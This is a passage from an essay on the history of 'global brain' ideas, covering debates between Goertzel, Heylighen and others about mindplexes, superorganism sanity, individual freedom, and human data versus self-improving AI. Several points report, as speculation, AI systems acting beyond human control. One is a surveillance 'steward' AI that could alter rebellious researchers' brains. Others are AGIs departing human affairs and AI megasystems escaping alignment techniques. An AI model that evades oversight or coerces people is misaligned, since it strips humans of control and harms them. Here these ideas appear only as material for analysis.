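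Goertzel then proposed giving these servers full minds with their own goals and feelings. Such a server would draw its ideas from the whole community and influence everyone's thinking through their shared language. He concluded that the result would clearly be a mindplex. This seems too quick, because a mind at the centre of a group may know what all the members think and still be just one more member with unusual influence. He would need some further reason to think that the group itself was aware.

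An AGI would be the human equivalent of the language server, managing the databases, mailing lists and vocabulary through which people communicate. It would build its thoughts from theirs and guide them in return. Taking part would be voluntary, but anyone who wanted to use the same channels as everyone else would have to use the AGI's products. In 2003 this global brain was a proposal that depended on an unfinished program.

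### The global brain as a brake

By February 2004 Goertzel had found a very different use for the global brain. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* is about how to get a good outcome from a "transcension", a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind. A singularity is one kind of transcension, but one could also happen slowly.

Goertzel weighed two options, which he called "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". An AI Buddha would improve itself without limit, guided by the values of happiness, growth and choice. An AI Big Brother, or "Singularity Steward", would be somewhat smarter than people and would aim for stability. It would watch for anyone developing dangerous technology, including self-improving AI, and allow a transcension only if the vast majority of humans agreed.

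Goertzel admitted that he had lost some of his enthusiasm for the global brain because it seemed dull beside a full transcension. The idea of the steward renewed his interest. He argued that an AGI that gathered everyone's thoughts, combined them and fed the results back would be well placed to guide humanity, and might help people create more rational and ethical institutions. In 2001 he had expected that Webmind would carry the global brain into superintelligence as soon as Webmind could improve itself, but he now thought the global brain might hold that process back.

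Goertzel saw a political danger in the steward, since whoever built it would probably use it for their own ends. He hoped that global politics would improve or that a small, well-intentioned group would build it. Neither would prevent abuse by a steward that could watch everyone and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Goertzel found the steward unappealing and preferred the AI Buddha, though he considered it riskier. He wanted experiments with simpler AI before anyone chose between them. He left open how to build the global brain he had in mind.

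### OpenCog, SingularityNET and Hyperon

Goertzel launched OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, in 2008. Like Webmind and Novamente, it stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links. According to the grants and contracts listed in Goertzel's CV, researchers in Hong Kong used it to work on video game characters, toy robots that could learn and bond with their owners, and software agents that help people choose media. These projects produced characters and robots that act as individuals, and the global brain had no function in them.

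Goertzel and others founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a marketplace for AI services that no single company controls. In a white paper that year, they proposed that AI programs with different owners should buy services from one another with a digital currency. A program summarising a document, for instance, could pay another to process a video in it. Goertzel had predicted similar trading between AI systems in 2001, and he hoped that general intelligence would eventually emerge from it. Selling the currency raised $36 million in December 2017. The marketplace opened to the public in 2019, but general intelligence has yet to emerge from it.

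OpenCog Hyperon is a complete rewrite of OpenCog, and its developers released an early version in 2024. Its programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the same network as the system's knowledge, so a program can examine and change its own code. That addresses a problem Goertzel had hoped to solve with the Java supercompiler. Hyperon can run on one machine, but its designers also intend it to run across decentralised networks such as SingularityNET's. The design does not, however, include the world's people as part of the mind.

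None of the leading AI models of 2026 comes from these projects. Goertzel has continued to argue that AGI should run on a decentralised network, so that no company or government can control it. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, he said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years.

Goertzel still considers some form of global brain likely, as he and Montes write in *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*. In a later book, he imagines many AGIs on the Internet that could temporarily adopt one another's goals, or merge into a group mind and separate again. An article in Mindplex Magazine, which is linked to SingularityNET, describes the groups people form online today as "proto-mindplexes" that are often tribal and narrow-minded, each consuming its own information inside a social media bubble.

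## Where Goertzel, Heylighen and the group disagreed

The members of the Global Brain Group agreed that an intelligent network was coming but disagreed on what would produce it and what living inside it would be like. Goertzel and Heylighen were still arguing about this in 2011, when Goertzel interviewed Heylighen for H+ Magazine, a publication about using technology to go beyond human limits.

### Built or grown

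In 1996 most of the list expected commercial software to make the Web intelligent without any guidance from theorists. Goertzel agreed that an intelligent Web was coming, and called the global Web mind irresistible because people never give up a technology that lets them do more. But he wanted to design it, because he thought its earliest stage would matter most. He argued that a child's first years shape it more than anything later, that the same was probably true of a young Web mind, and that anyone who preferred to wait and see was giving up the chance to influence it. His view that the Web mind was coming anyway fits poorly with his comparison of unorganised agents to randomly wired brain tissue, which implies that there would be no Web mind without a design.

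On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen argued that a global brain could arise without a plan, because groups that join gain a competitive advantage and the others have to copy them or fall behind. For the same reason, he thought the world was very unlikely to end up with rival global brains. In the Cold War, small differences in the speed of development had grown until the weaker bloc was under pressure to open up. China has since been a counterexample, since it blocks many foreign Internet services and its own technology companies have flourished with less foreign competition.

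The list also discussed "The Human Macro-Organism as Fungus", a spoof interview by David Williams about whether the global brain already existed. *Wired* published it in 1996, and Goertzel reprinted part of it. Its invented scientist, Dr. Viermenhouk, mocks Heylighen for wanting to plug people into a super-brain when they already belong to one. He says that language is all the connection they need and that most of them are too specialised to survive alone. But he considers the organism no better than its members, and compares it to a stupid fungus that will eat and grow until the food runs out, and then die.

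Heylighen took the joke well, but Turchin was deeply annoyed. He told the list that the author seemed genuinely outraged by the idea of direct links between brains, and that most people would feel the same.

The spoof was unfair about the plugs, since the learning rules that Heylighen and Bollen tested needed only mouse clicks. Heylighen partly agreed with the fictional doctor's main point. He wrote in the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ that society has some kind of collective mind even without computers, because ideas change as people pass them on. Before modern media, this mind took decades to develop a new insight.

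Heylighen organised the 2001 Brussels workshop partly at Goertzel's suggestion. Goertzel recalled in H+ Magazine that the participants disagreed on two main points. The first was whether the global brain already existed in roughly its future form or would change abruptly into something much stronger. The second was whether it would arise from ordinary technical and social development or would have to be engineered by a particular group.

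In his own talk, Goertzel argued for engineering and proposed using an advanced AI as the network's "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts one difficult problem at a time to all its specialised parts. In 2011 Heylighen saw no particular reason for a global brain to work this way, because billions of people and computers could handle many difficult problems at once. Goertzel answered that a problem far too hard for any one person might still need the whole network's attention, and Heylighen agreed that this deserved more study.

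Heylighen took a middle position in both of the workshop's disputes. He thought the global brain already partly existed but would still bring a few surprises, and that it would come partly from people who didn't know they were building it and partly from clever engineering.

Goertzel's own forecasts are some evidence on the matter. By 2011 he thought the most effective technologies were wikis, recommendation systems and smartphones. In 1996 he had more or less predicted recommendation systems and smartphones, but not wikis, which let volunteers build an encyclopaedia without central direction. He had also expected something like the Semantic Web, a plan for labelling web pages so that software could reason about them, but it had made little progress. Goertzel suspected that authors had no reason to add labels until many others did. Heylighen added that the world is too fuzzy for the fixed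 categories the plan required.

Goertzel suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could add the labels itself. Language models have since made many of the labels unnecessary by working directly from ordinary text. Most of the list's members were therefore right that commercial developers would make the network more intelligent. But companies such as OpenAI set out to build AGI, so this intelligence hardly arose by accident.

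### A sane or insane superorganism

Peter Russell had no doubt that a superorganism was developing, but he asked the list whether it would be sane. Using a theory of living systems, he had found 18 of the 19 characteristics of an organism in human society. The missing one was reproduction, which would mean colonising another planet. But civilisation seemed to him to behave like a cancer, whose cells live at the expense of the body and finally kill it. He blamed a self-centred, materialistic outlook, and thought people had to change inwardly before a healthy global brain could form.

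Goertzel quotes or summarises several replies. Gregory Stock thought Russell judged people too harshly, since selfishness and short-sightedness are biologically natural and modern society is wonderful despite them. Turchin shared Russell's low opinion of human nature but hoped to cure it, and said that Principia Cybernetica existed to provide the philosophy for a new consciousness. In his "optimistic scenario", individualism would cause a disaster bad enough to force drastic change but not to destroy humanity.

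Mayer-Kress thought the global brain might itself be the cure. He argued that every part of a complex system looks after its own interests, but if communication is strong enough, each part finds that it does better by supporting the whole, as citizens do by paying taxes. The system can also detect and stop those who break its rules. He wrote that in a world with a global brain, China would see that it was better off without mass car ownership, and Brazil would see that it was better off keeping its rainforest.

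China has instead been the world's largest car market since 2009. Brazil did reduce deforestation in the Amazon by about four fifths between 2004 and 2012, partly by using satellite images to find illegal clearing quickly. That is close to the mechanism Mayer-Kress described, but the images helped only while the national government was willing to enforce its laws, and clearing increased again in later years.

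Goertzel noticed that Mayer-Kress had not shown that the global brain would be sane. Mayer-Kress had only questioned whether it would inherit human neuroses. Even that part of his argument is doubtful, because a whole can differ greatly from its parts and still suffer from their faults. For example, a tumour can destroy a human mind, even though a mind is nothing like a cell.

Goertzel himself argued that society calls people insane when their picture of themselves and the world differs too much from everyone else's. A global brain has no society of its own kind to fit into, so its sanity depends only on whether its parts understand one another. He concluded that sanity was an engineering problem. Good software would help the parts work together, and people and AI agents could repair faults while the system was running, which doctors can do only crudely for a human brain.

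This definition doesn't cover what Russell feared. The departments of a tobacco company may understand one another perfectly and still sell cigarettes. A global brain could also be harmonious internally and still harm people or exhaust the planet, like the fungus in the satire. Repairs also depend on someone with both the authority and the will to make them.

Goertzel recognised part of this problem. He worried that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest, and that commercial pressure would then prevent good engineering. He hoped that a saner Web mind would make humanity saner and so weaken the "forces of greed". But a badly designed network could also make people less able to correct it.

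Evidence from social media gives his worry some support. Facebook's researchers found that a 2018 change to its ranking system rewarded angry posts, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The company earned its money from advertising, and its managers resisted some proposed fixes because they feared people would use the site less.

Making each service behave well may not be enough either. In 2024 lectures at the University of Lisbon, the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She warned that AI services owned by different companies could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that the usual techniques for keeping AI in line with human intentions would not control. Goertzel's engineering would then have to cover interactions between products that no single engineer controls.

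### Freedom inside a global brain

Everyone in the sanity debate thought a healthy global brain would be good, but Paulo Garrido thought people should probably kill it. He was writing on a separate Principia Cybernetica mailing list, and Heylighen forwarded his message to the group. Goertzel quotes it. Garrido argued that society is a tool for increasing the power and freedom of individuals, while an organism can exist only by limiting what its components do. The components of a social organism are people, so such an organism would defeat the purpose of society. He allowed an exception for a system that made every individual freer, perhaps one built on love. Otherwise, he thought, people might have every comfort but no reason to live.

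Goertzel found Garrido's message somewhat paranoid but well thought out. He replied that every major social change brings new freedoms and removes old ones, and that people judge the result by standards that vary between cultures. He added that those who wanted to kill the global brain would have no more influence than those who wanted to return to the jungle. Even if opponents would have that little influence, Garrido could still be right.

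Heylighen challenged the second premise. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ he compared the network's common rules to traffic rules. Drivers give up the freedom to use one side of the road, and in return they can travel almost anywhere safely. He also argued that a global brain needs people to differ, because if everyone made the same choices it would be no smarter than one person. Ants that always followed existing trails, for example, would starve once the food at the end ran out. He added that an intelligent Web would only give advice, though the wider community using it could still make laws.

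Heylighen developed the point about advice in H+ Magazine, where he said the global brain would give people as much freedom as they wanted. He compared it to a search engine's ordered list of results, where users can take the first if they don't want to think or keep scrolling if they do.

Goertzel replied that people can't be aware of everything that influences them. Their surroundings already affect them unconsciously, but those surroundings are fairly chaotic, whereas a mature global brain might push people in a coherent direction for its own purposes. He suspected that they would be less free but feel as free as ever, because people are good at telling themselves stories about their freedom.

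Heylighen answered that culture is far less chaotic than it looks. People get their language, manners and nearly all their beliefs from it, and they rarely notice. He thought a global brain would be easier to resist than culture, because it could keep a record of the information behind each recommendation for people to examine. He admitted that people might have less time to question its suggestions, but he had questioned assumptions all his life and had little fear for himself.

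Goertzel pointed out that both of them had grown up before the global brain had much influence. He suggested that it might offer freedom to the few who wanted it while shaping nearly everyone else not to want it. He was unsure, because the Internet had also helped eccentrics find one another, including people who speak Lojban, a language based on formal logic.

Goertzel's reply is stronger, because Heylighen's defence depends on people being able to inspect the advice they receive. Heylighen conceded in the interview that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle to a true global brain. Google did not explain its rankings and Amazon did not explain its recommendations, so outsiders could hardly tell whether either company favoured products for money. The FAQ had also promised that users' profiles would stay on their own computers, but the large Internet companies keep detailed profiles on theirs.

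The comparison with search results has also become less apt. Heylighen chose it because a search engine offered several results to choose from rather than a single answer. Chatbots usually give a single answer, and since 2024 Google has put an AI-written summary above many of its results. Users can still ask for alternatives or check the sources, but they now need more effort to see the range of options that Heylighen expected a global brain to show them.

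### The singularity and the question of human data

In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, Heylighen treated the global brain and the singularity as similar ideas. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the singularity, had suggested that an AI able to create a more intelligent AI might trigger it. Heylighen compared this to a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. But he dismissed the fear that AI will replace people, arguing that "something plus brain" will always be greater than that something alone. Chess is a counterexample, since the best programs no longer gain anything from a human partner.

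By 2011 Heylighen had a more definite position, which Goertzel read out in the H+ Magazine interview. Heylighen believed in a near-term transition to a radically higher level of intelligence, in the form of a global brain. He did not believe that autonomous superintelligent computers would appear soon, or that progress would accelerate towards infinite speed.

He expected progress to follow an S-curve, on which growth is nearly exponential at first, then steady, and finally stops. The standard equation for such a curve is:

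growth = rate × current size × (1 − current size ÷ ceiling)

While the current size is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential. As the size approaches the ceiling, the factor falls towards 0. This invented example starts at 1, roughly doubles each year to begin with, and has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Years | Exponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
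| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, nobody could tell from the figures which curve society was on. Heylighen thought it might already have reached the steady middle part of the S-curve, because people had felt overwhelmed by change since about 2000 and were adapting less well. He called this evidence "decidedly subjective". His suggestion has not held for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is exponential growth, although it could still be the early part of an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

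Heylighen's main argument against superintelligent computers, in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), was that intelligence is rooted in constant, rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, so it can't develop in a closed system. He criticised the philosopher David Chalmers for treating the singularity as the result of AI amplifying itself, and concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. *Return to Eden* (2013) makes the same case for a superhuman intelligence spread across all people and their tools. Goertzel disagreed with this conclusion but, according to CLEA, co-edited the book in which *Return to Eden* appeared.

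Goertzel saw the global brain as part of the singularity. He told Heylighen in H+ Magazine that someone, perhaps his own team, would create an AGI on a fairly modest network of computers within a few decades. The AGI would draw on the Internet for knowledge, join the global brain and make it far more intelligent. After using the global brain as an incubator, some AGIs would leave human affairs behind and develop in ways people could not understand. Those that stayed would advance more slowly, because people can absorb only so much change.

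Heylighen replied that the knowledge on the Internet mattered more than the AGI. Without the vast, mostly human-made data online, he argued, such a program could solve few real problems. It would also need contact with the world, and the best available sensors were people with smartphones. He cited Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which he suspected depended on facts gathered by millions of people.

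Goertzel agreed about Watson but said it only looked things up. He said a real AGI would read the same material and think about it, and might come up with ideas radically different from anything it had read.

The leading language models developed since then learned from human writing, which supports Heylighen's view of where AI systems get their start. In *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, Vasilaki (2025) even describes such models as a form of collective human knowledge that dialogue draws out. Her article is a theoretical interpretation based partly on her own conversations with ChatGPT, so it can't settle how much of a model's ability comes from the data.

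Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, are more informative. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its model R1-Zero this way, using automatic checks on its answers and no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But DeepSeek had started with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the method built on a huge amount of existing text.

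In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after this kind of training. The trained versions were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but when given many attempts, up to 256 in some tests, the original models solved more problems. The training seemed mainly to make the models better at finding solutions they could already reach. This favours Heylighen's view, although the result applies only to the models and methods the team tested.

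Other results favour Goertzel. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. One problem it worked on was how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size in 11-dimensional space. The best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593 that no human text contained.

AI has also begun to help build its successors. In *The Essays*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the futurist John Smart cites OpenAI's February 2026 statement that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had debugged its own training. Smart calls this recursive self-improvement. It is a step towards the self-improvement Goertzel predicted, but OpenAI's staff still decided what to train and why.

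The evidence suggests that Heylighen was right about the importance of human data but drew too strong a conclusion from it. He assumed that a system dependent on human knowledge would have to remain part of the human network. Companies instead copied much of that knowledge into their own data centres and trained models on it. Where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, a model can then keep learning by trial and error. His argument is more convincing for tasks where results can be checked only by people or in the physical world. The results also support Goertzel's belief that AI would go beyond the text it had learned from.

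Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, reviewed in Undark (2026), offers a compromise between the two views. Wright updates Teilhard's noosphere by imagining something like a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs as well as human brains. Heylighen has also continued to write about the noosphere. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), he and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson discussed people becoming neurons in a planetary brain. In March 2026, Heylighen published a post in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, titled "Why LLMs are Not Sentient", whose subtitle connects this to existential risk, and another about AI's lack of goal-directedness.

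Goertzel said in 2011 that he saw no clear reason why AIs that outgrew the global brain should destroy humanity. He is still optimistic about AGI. The podcast host Liron Shapira, introducing a more recent debate with him, said that Goertzel strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has become one of the best-known pessimists about AI.
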